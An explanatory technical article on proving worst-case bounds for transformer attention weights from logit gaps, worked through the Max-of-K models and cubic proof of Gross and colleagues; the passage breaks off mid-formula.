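# Certifying softmax attention with worst-case logit-gap bounds

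## What an attention head computes and how a score gap bounds its attention

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of discrete symbols, or tokens, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's attention heads carry information from some positions in the sequence to others. For every position, a head computes shares that sum to one, and each share sets how much that position takes from another. Researchers often plot these shares to infer what a trained head does, for instance that it picks out the largest number in a list. Such a plot covers only the inputs they ran, whereas a logit-gap bound guarantees that the right token receives at least some stated share for every possible input. Proving the bound requires only the differences between the scores from which the head computes its shares, and in a small enough model one can tabulate every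 such difference.

### From tokens to attention weights

The whole calculation fits on a page for a model with one layer and one head. Full-sized transformers also have a multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons, after each attention layer. An "attention-only" transformer omits these blocks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove accuracy guarantees for attention-only models trained to output the largest number in a short list, and their notation suits the general case.

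An embedding matrix E has one row for each token in the model's fixed vocabulary, and a positional matrix P has one row for each position. At each position in the sequence, the model first adds the token's row of E to the position's row of P. The resulting vector is called the residual stream because each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it.

The head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. Multiplying a position's vector by Q gives its query, multiplying it by K gives its key, and multiplying it by V gives its value. To compare two positions, the head takes the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and divides by √d, where d is the head dimension, the length of those vectors. The result is the attention score (many authors say attention logit). For one query with scores s₁ to sₙ, the softmax function then produces the attention weights:

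a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query position. Finally, an unembedding matrix U turns the residual stream into output logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest output logit is the model's answer. These output logits are different from the attention logits.

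The models that Gross and colleagues study produce an answer only at the last position, so the last token is the only query that matters. All n positions, including the last, serve as keys for it.

### How the output splits into tables

The central observation of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes and what it does with it. Apart from the softmax, every step in this calculation is a matrix multiplication or an addition, so the whole expression expands into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output logits.

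A model with one layer and one head has two such paths. The direct path runs from the query token's embedding straight to the unembedding. The other path goes through the head and combines a query-key circuit, which computes the attention weights, with an output-value circuit, which computes what each attended token does to the output logits. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. If we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the model's nonlinearity comes from the softmax.

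Multiplying the weight matrices together in advance turns each circuit into a lookup table. The product of the embedding, query, transposed key and transposed embedding matrices, which Gross and colleagues call EQKE, has one entry for each pair of query token and key token. They use five such tables.

| Table | Row | Column | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | query token | key token | the token part of an attention score, before division by √d |
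| EQKP | query token | key position | the part of the score due to position, before division by √d |
| EVOU | attended token | output token | the contribution to an output logit if the head puts all its weight on that token |
| PVOU | attended position | output token | the same for the position's own contribution |
| EU | query token | output token | the direct path's contribution to an output logit |

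To limit the effect of the two positional tables, EQKP and PVOU, Gross and colleagues add the average positional vector to the token embeddings on the key side. The tables then hold only each position's deviation from that average. On the query side, they add the last position's vector, because the query is always at that position.

The output logits are the weighted average of the EVOU and PVOU rows for the attended tokens and positions, plus one row of EU. This rewriting of the model is exact, but it depends on the model being simple. In a second layer, queries and keys come from a residual stream to which the first layer's heads have already written, so a score no longer depends on just two tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers apply before each layer. Size is another obstacle. A table for 64 tokens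 has 4,096 entries, but they point out that a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives some 2.5 billion.

### The softmax gap inequality

Suppose that one position holds the right token, and write s* for its score and a* for its weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(s*) gives

a* = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−(s* − s_j)) over all other positions j)

The scores now appear only as differences s* − s_j. Each difference is a logit gap, the amount by which the right token's score exceeds a rival's. If every one of the n−1 gaps is at least γ, then every term in the sum is at most e^(−γ), and so

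a* ≥ 1 / (1 + (n−1)e^(−γ))

This is the softmax gap inequality. With four positions, a gap of 0 guarantees the leading position a quarter of the attention, the same share it would get under uniform attention. A gap of 3 guarantees 0.87, and a gap of 5 guarantees 0.98. When every other position scores exactly γ lower, the two sides are equal, so no bound that depends only on n and γ can be tighter.

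The inequality is standard and appears in several forms. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) states it as a bound on the distance between the head's weights and the pattern that puts all the weight on one key. The absolute differences between the two patterns sum to at most 2(n−1)e^(−γ)/(1+(n−1)e^(−γ)). This sum is always twice the weight missing from the favoured key, so the two forms are equivalent. *Sessa* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the missing weight is at most (n−1)e^(−γ). This bound is nearly as tight when the gap is large but much looser when it is small. With four positions and a gap of 1.5, the full inequality guarantees the favoured key a weight of about 0.60, while the simpler one guarantees 0.33. For a gap below ln(n−1), which is 1.10 here, the weight guaranteed by the simpler version is negative, so the bound is useless.

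One can also fix the weight in advance and solve for the gap. To guarantee a weight of at least 1−ε, the gap has to be at least

γ = ln((n−1)(1−ε)/ε)

For four positions, a guaranteed attention weight of 0.9 requires a gap of ln 27, or 3.30, and a weight of 0.99 requires 5.69. A head can reach any of these values without changing its ranking of the tokens. As *Sessa* notes, multiplying all query and key vectors by a common factor c multiplies every score, and therefore every gap, by c². Doubling the vectors turns a gap of 1.5 into a gap of 6, which raises the guaranteed weight from 0.60 to 0.99. A useful bound therefore depends on how strongly a head prefers a token as well as which token it prefers, and the strength has to come from the head's actual parameters.

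In the verification literature, a certificate is a computed number together with a proof that the true quantity is no worse than that number. Gross and colleagues build their certificates from a program and a general argument. The program takes the weights of a particular model and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any model of that architecture, the number the program returns is a valid lower bound. Here, the program finds γ and evaluates a fraction, and the derivation above is the argument.

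A bound is sound if it is never wrong, and tight if it is close to the true value. Zero is a sound but uninformative lower bound on any attention weight. Ataei complains that existing verifiers for attention are sound but come with no guarantee of tightness, so a poor certificate could result from either a fragile model or a crude method.

Pessimising means replacing an untracked quantity with its worst possible value. This happened in the derivation when every rival was assigned the smallest gap of any rival. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation". Ablation is the common practice of overwriting part of a model, for instance with zeros, to see how much the rest depends on it. In a proof, the part has to be overwritten with whatever does the most harm. Pessimising keeps a bound sound but usually loosens it.

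### Three tokens worked through

This invented example has a vocabulary of three tokens, ordered A < B < C, and a head that is supposed to attend to the largest token present. The attention scores below are already divided by √d and do not depend on position.

| Query token | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |

Suppose B is the largest token in the sequence. Then C is absent, so the query must be A or B, only the first two rows can occur, and B's only possible rival is A. B's score exceeds A's by 2 in row A and by 1.5 in row B, so the worst gap is 1.5. At most three of the four positions can hold A, so the inequality gives B a weight of at least 1/(1+3e^(−1.5)), or about 0.599.

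This one calculation covers all fifteen sequences of length four whose largest token is B, and it doesn't require running the model. This works because a key's score depends only on the query token and the key token. Every score in a sequence is therefore an entry of the table, so a bound that holds for every relevant pair of entries holds for every sequence built from them. The saving is modest for fifteen sequences but grows quickly. With 64 tokens and four positions, the 4,096 entries of EQKE cover almost 16.8 million sequences. In the example, the bound is also as tight as possible, because the sequence A, A, A, B gives B a weight of exactly 0.599.

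If C is the largest token, all three rows can occur. The smallest gap is then 2, between C and B in the first two rows, so C gets a weight of at least 0.71.

All these subtractions are within a single row. The softmax is applied to each query separately, and adding the same number to all of a query's scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. If row B's scores were 101, 102.5 and 104.5, its attention weights would be the same. Comparing entries from different rows is therefore meaningless for the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues list the lack of a common scale across queries as a technical difficulty in reading query-key tables.

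Ignoring the rows can make a bound much looser. Across the queries A and B, the score of B ranges from 2 to 2.5 and the score of A ranges from 0 to 1. From these intervals alone, we must assume the lowest score for B and the highest for A, which leaves a gap of 1 and a guaranteed weight of 0.48. This bound is sound but loose, because the two extremes belong to different queries and never occur together. Ataei gives the general formula for turning score intervals into weight intervals. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends findings about a single input to a neighbourhood of inputs, observes that independent intervals cannot give a better weight bound, so it tracks the difference between two scores directly. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) reach a matching conclusion for the quantity computed from the weights further down the network. They prove that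 their method gives the tightest sound bound that score intervals allow, and they name correlations between scores as one of the things a better bound would have to use. A row difference is a simple way to use these correlations. In the example, query B raises the scores of both A and B, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared increase.

A positive gap is enough to prove that B receives more attention than any single rival, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* skips the softmax weight calculation for claims of this type. The inequality is needed when a claim depends on how much attention B receives.

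The entries of a trained model's EQKE have not yet been divided by √d, so differences between them overstate the logit gap. With a head dimension of 32, a row difference of 1.5 in EQKE is a logit gap of only 0.27, and the guaranteed weight drops to 0.30.

### Repeated tokens and the effect of position

The right token may occur more than once. If m positions hold it, all with the same score, and the other n−m positions trail by at least γ, the same division as before shows that the copies together receive a weight of at least

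m / (m + (n−m)e^(−γ))

In the example, two copies of B share at least 0.82 of the attention and three copies share at least 0.93. Each extra copy adds to B's weight and takes the place of a rival, so the single-copy bound of 0.60 is the worst case and holds for the combined weight however many times B appears. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses the same argument for a general set of target keys, splitting the softmax denominator into a target part and a remainder. It shows that the attention outside the set is at most N·e^(−γ), where N is the number of other keys. This version assumes only that one target is present, so it does not count the weight that further copies add.

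The bound must also account for position. Suppose that being at position i adds b_i to a token's score. The gap between the right token at position i and a rival at position j is then the gap from the token table plus b_i − b_j. If every b_i is between −r and r, the gap shrinks by at most 2r, since position can lower the right token's score by r and raise the rival's by r. The same limit holds for any other change that moves each score by at most r. In the three-token example, position effects of up to 0.2 in either direction would reduce the worst gap from 1.5 to 1.1 and the guaranteed weight from 0.60 to 0.50.

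That correction is somewhat too pessimistic, because it puts all three rivals in the most favourable position at once. Gross and colleagues do better by sorting the positional contributions and giving the right token the worst positions available to it, so that each position is used only once. Suppose that for query B the four positions contribute 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, in order. A single B must be last, because it is the query. Its gaps to the three copies of A are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and its weight is 0.53.

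### From attention to the right answer

The inequality does not show that the model's output is correct, because it concerns only the query-key circuit and the output also depends on the value-output table and the direct path. A head can attend to the right token and still contribute to a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found a mild case in their trained models, where the value-output table fails to copy the smallest few numbers in the vocabulary, so even full attention to one of them does not guarantee the right answer. Elhage and colleagues describe a different case in small language models. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Attention to "keep" is appropriate in all four phrases, but what the head copies from it does not depend on the query token.

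How much attention is enough depends on the values. In the earlier sequence A, A, A, B, the final token B has a weight of 0.599 and the three copies of A have a combined weight of 0.401. Suppose that full attention to B would put B's output logit 3 above C's, and that full attention to A would put C's output logit 5 above B's. The head then contributes 0.599 × 3 − 0.401 × 5, or about −0.21, to B's lead over C. Unless the direct path makes up the difference, the model gives the wrong answer even though most of its attention is on the right token. The head's contribution favours B only if B's weight is above 5/8, and by the inverse formula a logit gap of more than ln 5, or about 1.61, guarantees this. If full attention to A put C's output logit only 2 above B's, the existing gap of 1.5 would be more than enough.

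A proof about outputs also needs the attention bound. Gross and colleagues note that if a proof takes the worst case over all possible attention weights, including those that ignore the largest token, it guarantees an accuracy of 0%. A token with a less harmful value can do more damage overall if it draws enough attention away from the right token, so the worst sequence may not contain the tokens with the most harmful values.

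## The Max-of-K attention matrix, read as a figure and as inequalities

The three-token example used made-up scores. Gross and colleagues computed real ones from transformers they trained on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K integers. They plot the resulting EQKE matrix as a heatmap, from which a reader can infer how the head behaves, and also give it to a program that computes a proven bound on that behaviour.

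### The trained models

Most of the work uses K = 4. The tokens are the integers from 0 to 63. The model's vectors and its single attention head both have dimension 32, so √d is √32, or about 5.66. The model has no layer normalisation and no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication), which leaves just 8,320 trained numbers. It can receive 64⁴, or 16,777,216, different sequences. Gross and colleagues chose four positions because this was the longest input for which they could still run the model on every sequence. Gross told the podcast host Filan in *40*, a March 2025 episode, that this takes about a minute. Running every sequence gives the model's exact accuracy, which can be used to measure how loose a bound is when it needs less computation.

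Gross's slides for an earlier talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, include an example of a correct answer. For the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the model's output logit is 32.6 for the token 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63, so the model answers 62.

Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs, with every integer equally likely at every position. A run made one pass through this data in 3,000 steps and took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each with a different random seed, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The models' mean accuracy over all possible inputs is 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, so an average model gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong. The researchers closely inspected the model with seed 123, then computed summary statistics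 to check that the other models work in the same way.

### The five matrices

Let P_avg be the average of the four rows of P, and let P_last be the row for the last position. To move the average position into the token embeddings, Gross and colleagues regroup the sum for token t at position i:

E[t] + P[i] = (E[t] + P_avg) + (P[i] − P_avg)

Ē is the matrix with rows E[t] + P_avg, P̂ is the matrix with rows P[i] − P_avg, and E_q is the matrix with rows E[t] + P_last. With this notation, we can define the five tables exactly. The last column gives averages over the 151 models.

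| Matrix | Definition | Shape | In the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_q Q Kᵀ Ēᵀ | 64 × 64 | after division by √32, scores rise by 1.236 per step in the key token |
| EQKP | E_q Q Kᵀ P̂ᵀ | 64 × 4 | after division by √32, entries have a size of about 0.31 |
| EVOU | Ē V O U | 64 × 64 | off-diagonal entries lie 21.68 below the diagonal entry |
| PVOU | P̂ V O U | 4 × 64 | negligible |
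| EU | E_q U | 64 × 64 | entries have a size of about 2.54 |

For query token q, the attention score of token t at position i is exactly (EQKE[q, t] + EQKP[q, i]) / √32.

Moving the average position into Ē makes the entries of EQKP small, which makes it easier to see whether position matters. It adds the same amount, E_q[q] Q Kᵀ P_avgᵀ, to every entry of row q, so the logit gaps don't change. The colours of the heatmap can change, because the amount differs from row to row.

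### Reading the heatmap

In the EQKE heatmap, rows are query tokens, numbered 0 to 63 from top to bottom, and columns are key tokens, numbered 0 to 63 from left to right. Gross and colleagues infer from the gradual change in colour from left to right that the head pays more attention to larger tokens. The colour changes little from top to bottom, so this preference hardly depends on the query. They take the heatmap's light and dark bands to mean that some query tokens are better than others at focusing the head on large numbers.

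The bands can have two causes that are hard to tell apart by eye. If every entry in a row is higher by the same amount, the row looks different from its neighbours but produces the same attention weights. If the entries rise more steeply from left to right, every gap in the row is larger and the head focuses better.

A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each built from one number per row and one number per column. Each entry of a term is the product of its row's number, its column's number, and the term's singular value, which is the same for every entry. The row numbers and the column numbers each form a vector of unit length, so the singular value measures how much the term contributes. For EQKE, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 across the models, and the next largest averages about 13.

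One layer therefore accounts for almost everything in the heatmap. Its row numbers, one for each query, are roughly equal. Its column numbers increase with the key token, which produces the average rise of 1.236 per step. Every row of the layer is the same rising pattern multiplied by that row's number, so rows with larger numbers are steeper. This supports reading the bands as differences in focus, but the differences are modest. Because the 64 row numbers have a mean of 0.1243 and form a vector of length one, their standard deviation must be about 0.013, so the slopes typically differ from the average by about a tenth.

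Position seems to matter even less. The typical EQKP entry of 0.31 is a quarter of one token step. When Gross and colleagues set all of EQKP to zero in every model, the mean accuracy was 0.9993, compared with 0.9992 before.

The diagonal of the EVOU heatmap stands out, which means that attending to a token mainly raises that token's own output logit. The exceptions are roughly the seven smallest integers, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of these. In the EU heatmap, Gross and colleagues find a slight bias towards large answers for nearly every query, which they attribute to the training data, since the maximum of four random integers is usually large. Overall, the model attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to.

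### Reading the rows as inequalities

The evidence so far consists of pictures, averages and a measurement of overall accuracy. A guarantee takes the same matrix and looks for its worst entries. Fix a query token q and a largest token m. In row q, column m holds the score of the right token, and the columns to its left hold the scores of every possible rival. The worst gap due to the tokens is

γ(q, m) = (EQKE[q, m] − the largest EQKE[q, k] with k < m) / √32

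As in the three-token example, only rows with q ≤ m count, which leaves 87,360 differences between a correct token and a rival. A program can find the smallest ones without computing them all. It goes along each row from left to right, stores the highest entry so far, and subtracts that value from the next entry. Some of Gross and colleagues' proofs use similar running maxima but cover only sequences in which every smaller token is at least a few steps below the maximum, so they stop the running maximum a few columns before m.

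The average slope gives an idea of the attention weights. If every step were worth exactly 1.236, the largest token would get e^1.236, or about 3.44, times as much attention as a token one below it. With three such tokens in the sequence, the largest token's weight would be 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 0.53. Its weight would be 0.80 if the three tokens were two steps below it, and 0.93 if they were three steps below.

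These figures aren't guarantees, because an average slope doesn't bound any single step. Suppose an invented row has scaled scores of 0, 1.3, 3.7, 3.6 and 4.94 for tokens 0 to 4. The scores rise by 1.235 per step on average, almost the same as in the trained models. But token 3 scores 0.1 less than token 2, so in the sequence 2, 2, 3, 2, with these scores for query 2, token 3 gets a weight of only 0.23, less than the 0.25 it would get if attention were uniform. A certificate has to use the smallest step in each row, which here is −0.1.

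In the main part of their paper, Gross and colleagues describe the scores in the real rows as increasing monotonically, but in an appendix they write that attention is "mostly" monotonic. For the seed-123 model, they divided the score difference between pairs of tokens by the number of steps between them and found a mean of 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.13. This narrow spread understates how much single steps vary, because the quotient for two tokens ten steps apart is already an average over ten steps, in which irregularities partly cancel.

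The singular values don't rule out a bad entry either. A remainder whose largest singular value is 13 could change the difference between two entries in a row by up to √2 × 13, or about 18. Dividing by √32 gives 3.3, which is more than two token steps. The true effect is probably much smaller, but a proof would have to establish that.

Position weakens a worst-case guarantee more than it affects performance in practice. If EQKP can move each score by up to 0.31 in either direction, it can shrink a gap by 0.62. With the average slope, this lowers the weight of the largest token against three other tokens one step below from 0.53 to 0.38. At three steps below, the weight falls only from 0.93 to 0.88. Because 0.31 is an average, a certificate has to use the actual EQKP entries in each row. Setting EQKP to zero had almost no effect on accuracy because that experiment measured the typical effect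 of position over all inputs, whereas a worst-case bound always has to allow for the least favourable ordering.

### What turns the computation into a proof

A program that prints the smallest gap in a table is only part of a proof. In Gross and colleagues' terms, the program is C and the general argument described earlier is Q. In their proofs, C returns a lower bound on the model's average performance. A complete proof also needs a trace, the record of running C on a particular model M, which establishes that C(M) equals some value b. Together, Q and the trace prove that M's average performance is at least b.

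The simplest useful C runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and returns the fraction the model gets right. Q is then a single line, because the returned number is the accuracy by definition, but the trace is very long. C could instead return 0 for any model, which would make the proof very short but show only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The attention bound lies between these extremes, since its C only has to compute EQKE and EQKP and find the worst gaps.

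Because Q holds for all weights, it cannot assume that the interpretation of the heatmap is correct, or even that scores rise with the key token. If a model's EQKE had no clear pattern, C would still return a valid bound, but a poor one. The interpretation therefore affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is sound. A new model also needs no new argument. Gross and colleagues ran the same computations on all 151 models, whereas a researcher who relies on heatmaps has to look at each model's plots or trust that they resemble the ones already seen.

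They measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the trace. Q hardly affects the length, because a list of the model's weights alone would be much longer than any reasonable Q. The effort of finding the proof doesn't count either, as Gross explained to Filan. Someone could study heatmaps for months before writing C without making the proof any longer.

### One array for the plot and the bound

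The formula for EQKE appears twice in the slides by Gross, both times labeled "Attention Score". It appears first with the interpretation that the model attends more to bigger tokens and copies them, and later in an outline of the proofs that require less compute.

*Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, includes the functions for one of the proofs, written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. One function takes EQKE, EQKP and the scale factor √d as inputs. Its comments list preconditions (assumptions about the inputs) and postconditions (what the output guarantees if those assumptions hold). One precondition is that EQKE[q, k] is the attention paid from query q to key token k. "Attention" here must mean the unscaled score, because the function adds entries of EQKE and EQKP, divides by √d and only then applies the softmax.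 A reader of the heatmap interprets each cell the same way.

For each combination of a query, a largest token, a smaller rival and a number of copies of that rival, the function finds the lowest possible weight on the largest token by sorting positions as described earlier. It reverses the order to find the highest. According to the postcondition, the true weight lies between these two values for every ordering of the tokens before the query. A plotting function applied to the same EQKE array would draw the heatmap.

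The function doesn't check its preconditions. The transpose of EQKE, with queries and keys swapped, has the same 64 × 64 shape, so if someone passed it in by mistake, the function would run normally and return numbers that guarantee nothing about the model. The mistake would be obvious in a heatmap, because the colours would change from top to bottom instead of left to right.

The slides also contain a small mismatch of this kind. The preconditions of the next function define EVOU and PVOU from the plain matrices E and P, without moving the average position from one to the other. A reader has to work through the code to see that this is harmless. The function adds the positional and token contributions before it finds the worst output token, so moving the average between them would not change their sum.

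### Rounding errors and unchecked steps

Q is an argument about real numbers, but the models use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are rounded to about seven significant digits. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap in the proof. They say closing it would require a proven limit ε on the difference between the computed bound and the bound in exact arithmetic, and a limit ε′ on the difference between the model's accuracy when run on a computer and its accuracy in exact arithmetic. The guaranteed accuracy would then be b − ε − ε′. They expect that existing methods can supply both limits, but leave this to future work.

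The rounding errors are probably tiny compared with a typical row difference in EQKE, which is about 7 per token step before scaling. Accuracy is more sensitive to these errors because each answer is either right or wrong. If two output logits are almost equal, even a tiny error can change the model's answer, and the limit ε′ would have to account for every sequence in which this could happen.

No computer has checked the argument Q either. In a proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle, one writes a proof in a formal language and the software verifies every step. Gross, one of Coq's developers, told Filan that the argument for these models was "currently on pen and paper", although one could carry it out in a proof assistant. The paper gives full proofs for the method that checks every triple of tokens, but only sketches some of the proofs for the methods that need less computation.

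Two errors in the code in the Topos slides show why a formal check would be worthwhile. The first is in the comments for the function that compares output logits. They describe a lower bound on how far a wrong answer's logit exceeds the right one's, but proving the model correct requires an upper bound, which the code is designed to compute. The second error affects the result. When the final function counts the sequences that the model provably gets right, it includes every sequence whose first three tokens all equal the maximum, without testing them. The paper's pseudocode does include this test. The omission affects at most 2,080 sequences, or 0.012% of the total, so the bound would barely change. Still, the slides' version of C is not sound for all weights, and an attempt to verify it in a proof assistant would have failed at this point.

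### What the picture hides and what the bound hides

With a slope of 1.236 per step, the scaled scores in a row of EQKE span about 78 units from token 0 to token 63. If the heatmap has 256 shades, each shade covers about 0.3 units. The drop of 0.1 in the invented row above could fall within a single shade, yet it would make the head attend more to the wrong token. Even an error of a full token step would change the colour of just one cell among 4,096, by only about four shades.

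Testing the model on random inputs might not reveal the problem either. Suppose EQKE[10, 39] is slightly too high, so that for query 10 the head attends more to 39 than to 40. The error matters when the sequence ends in 10, contains 39 and has 40 as its maximum. Only 240 of the 16.8 million sequences do, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 87% of the time. The row minimum always takes the bad entry into account.

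However, the row minimum gives little information about the rest of the row. For example, one row might have scores 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another 0, 2, 50, 52 and 54. The smallest gap is 2 in both, so the certificate guarantees the same weight for both and does not show that they differ. A heatmap would immediately show the large jump in the second row, and a researcher would want to know why the head treats the first two tokens so differently from the others.

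Gross and colleagues similarly observe that their proofs computing the whole of EQKE use hardly any understanding of the mechanism, at best the idea that the model attends to the largest token and that everything else is noise. They use the head's general preference for larger tokens only when they replace EQKE with a simpler approximation to save work. Even then, they don't use the fact that the scores rise almost in a straight line. Neither the heatmap nor the row minimum explains how the embedding, query and key matrices combine to produce this pattern, since both are computed after those matrices have been multiplied.

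The heatmaps helped to design the bounds. Gross told Filan that the procedure was to decide how much computation the proof may use, then look at each part of the model and use that computation where the variation is largest. The small entries of EQKP suggested that little would be lost by assuming the worst ordering of the tokens instead of checking each ordering separately. If position had mattered more, this shortcut would still have given a sound bound, but the bound might have been too loose to be useful.

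## The proof that checks every triple of tokens

To turn a bound on attention into a bound on accuracy, a proof has to combine it with what the head copies and with the direct path. The cubic proof is the tightest method Gross and colleagues found, apart from running the model on every input. It checks every combination of a largest token, a last token and one other token, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The number of possible inputs grows with the fourth power for lists of four tokens, and faster for longer lists.

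### A right answer as 63 negative numbers

The model is right when the largest token m has a higher output logit than each of the 63 other tokens. For a fixed last token q and wrong answer z, four quantities describe how the head treats tokens and positions.

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a_t | EQKE[q, t] / √d | token t's part of the attention score |
| b_i | EQKP[q, i] / √d | position i's part of the attention score |
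| v_t | EVOU[t, z] − EVOU[t, m] | how far full attention to token t would put z above m |
| w_i | PVOU[i, z] − PVOU[i, m] | the same for position i |

If α_i is the attention weight of position i and t_i is the token there, z leads m by exactly

EU[q, z] − EU[q, m] + the sum over all positions i of α_i (v_(t_i) + w_i)

The answer is right if this number is negative for every z. The first two terms are the direct path. The rest is an average of row differences in EVOU and PVOU, weighted by the softmax. Because the number is a sum of these parts, a proof can bound each part separately and add the bounds.

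We can call v_t the harm of token t. The harm is usually negative for the largest token, m, because attending to m raises m's own output logit.

### Putting all the weight on the worst token

A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the harm of the most harmful token in the sequence is a sound upper bound on the token part of the average. But this bound is too loose to be useful for a head that copies. If a sequence contains a token t smaller than m, the wrong answer z can be t itself. Full attention to t would put t's output logit about 22 above m's, and the direct path, whose entries have a size of about 2.5, is far too small to reverse that. The test therefore fails for practically every sequence with two different tokens. Only the 64 sequences that repeat one token can pass, and they make up 0.0004% of all inputs, so the accuracy that the naive argument certifies rounds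 to 0%.

The argument wrongly treats the weights as free variables. In the model, the scores determine the weights, so a worst-case search may choose the tokens but must use the weights those tokens produce.

A less harmful token can then do more damage, as in the following invented example, where position has no effect. A token's draw is e^(a_t), so its attention weight is its draw divided by the sum of all draws in the sequence.

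| Token | Draw | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| m, the largest token | 10 | −20 |
| q, the last token | 1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 30 |
| y | 4 | 15 |

Suppose m and q each occupy one position and two positions are free. With two copies of x, the average harm is (−200 + 0 + 60) / 13, or about −10.8. With two copies of y, it is (−200 + 0 + 120) / 19, or about −4.2. The second sequence is closer to a wrong answer, although y is only half as harmful as x. The naive bound for the first sequence is +30.

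### From arbitrary sequences to pure ones

Searching over all choices of tokens would again mean going through every input. Gross and colleagues avoid this by proving a series of results about which sequences can be the worst. The proofs use direct algebra, but one piece of bookkeeping shows the idea behind most of them.

Let s be the average harm in some sequence, leaving aside the small positional terms w_i for now. A token's excess is (v_t − s) e^(a_t), which is its harm minus the average, multiplied by its draw. If we multiply each token's excess by the factor e^(b_i) for its position and add the results, the total is zero, because s is the average. Suppose we then change the sequence but keep the old s. The new average is above s if the total becomes positive and below s if it becomes negative.

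Lemma 3 describes what happens when two tokens swap places. The average rises if the token with the larger excess moves to the position that gets more attention, and falls if it moves to the position that gets less. When both tokens have the same draw, only their harm matters, and the weights of all the other positions stay the same. When the draws differ, the swap also changes how much attention is left for the rest of the sequence. This change can outweigh the direct effect of the swap, so moving the more harmful token to a position that gets more attention sometimes helps the model.

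Theorem 4 uses the lemma to find the worst ordering. If the positions before the query are sorted by how much attention they attract, and a token y sits between two copies of x, then swapping y with one copy raises the average and swapping it with the other lowers it, because y moves up the list in one case and down in the other. One of these swaps makes the ordering worse, so the worst ordering must keep equal tokens together in the sorted list. A separate lemma covers ties, where a swap changes nothing. If the free positions hold only copies of m and of one other token, this leaves two orderings to test, with the copies of m in either the least or the most attended positions. This saves little with three free positions, but with nine free positions and four copies of the other token, it reduces 126 orderings to two.

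The argument fails if the average includes the positional terms w_i, because a swap could then increase the harm from a token while reducing the harm from a position, or the reverse. Theorem 6 therefore bounds these terms separately, using the naive argument, which assumes that the position with the largest w_i gets all the attention. The proof uses different attention weights for EVOU and PVOU, a combination that no real input can produce. The bound is still sound, and it is only slightly looser because the entries of PVOU are tiny.

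The remaining sequences mix several smaller tokens. The paper calls a sequence pure if it has at most three different tokens: the largest token, the last token and one other, which may occur several times. Lemma 8 compares a mixed sequence with the two purer sequences we get by replacing one of its tokens with another, and shows that at least one of them is at least as bad as the mixed sequence.

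The earlier example shows the replacement step. With x in one free position and y in the other, the average harm is (−200 + 0 + 30 + 60) / 16, or −6.875. Relative to this average, x has an excess of 36.875 × 1 = 36.875, and y has an excess of 21.875 × 4 = 87.5. Replacing x with y raises the total excess from 0 to 50.625. Dividing by the new sum of draws, 19, gives a rise of 2.66, which takes the average to −4.2. Replacing y with x instead lowers the total by the same 50.625. The sum of draws is then 13, so the average falls by 3.89 to −10.8, and the mixed sequence's average lies between those of the two pure sequences.

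This conclusion holds for any numbers. If the two tokens have different excesses, one replacement adds the difference and the other subtracts it, so one raises the average and the other lowers it. If the excesses are equal, all three sequences have the same average. Position factors change the size of each move but not its direction.

Theorem 7 repeats the step until all the free positions hold the same token, so for a given largest token, last token and number of free positions, the worst sequence always has this form. If the model is right when the free positions all hold x and when they all hold y, it is right for every mixture of x and y, and the same is true of any larger set of tokens that pass individually. Gross and colleagues call this the convexity of softmax. It holds for each wrong answer z separately, which is enough because the model is right when every wrong answer has a lower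 logit than the correct one.

People had to find and write all these arguments themselves. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper in this line of research, identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models.

### Testing cases and counting sequences

The algorithm first computes the five tables. It then loops over the largest token m, the last token q (which can't exceed m), and the number c of positions before the last that hold a token smaller than m. For each combination and every third token t′ below m, it tests the pure sequence with c copies of t′ and m in the remaining positions before the last.

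Each test computes the softmax weights for the two extreme orderings and multiplies them by the harms. It then adds the worst positional and direct-path contributions. If the result is negative for both orderings, no wrong answer can overtake m, and t′ passes.

If n of the third tokens pass, the algorithm adds

C(k−1, c) × n^c

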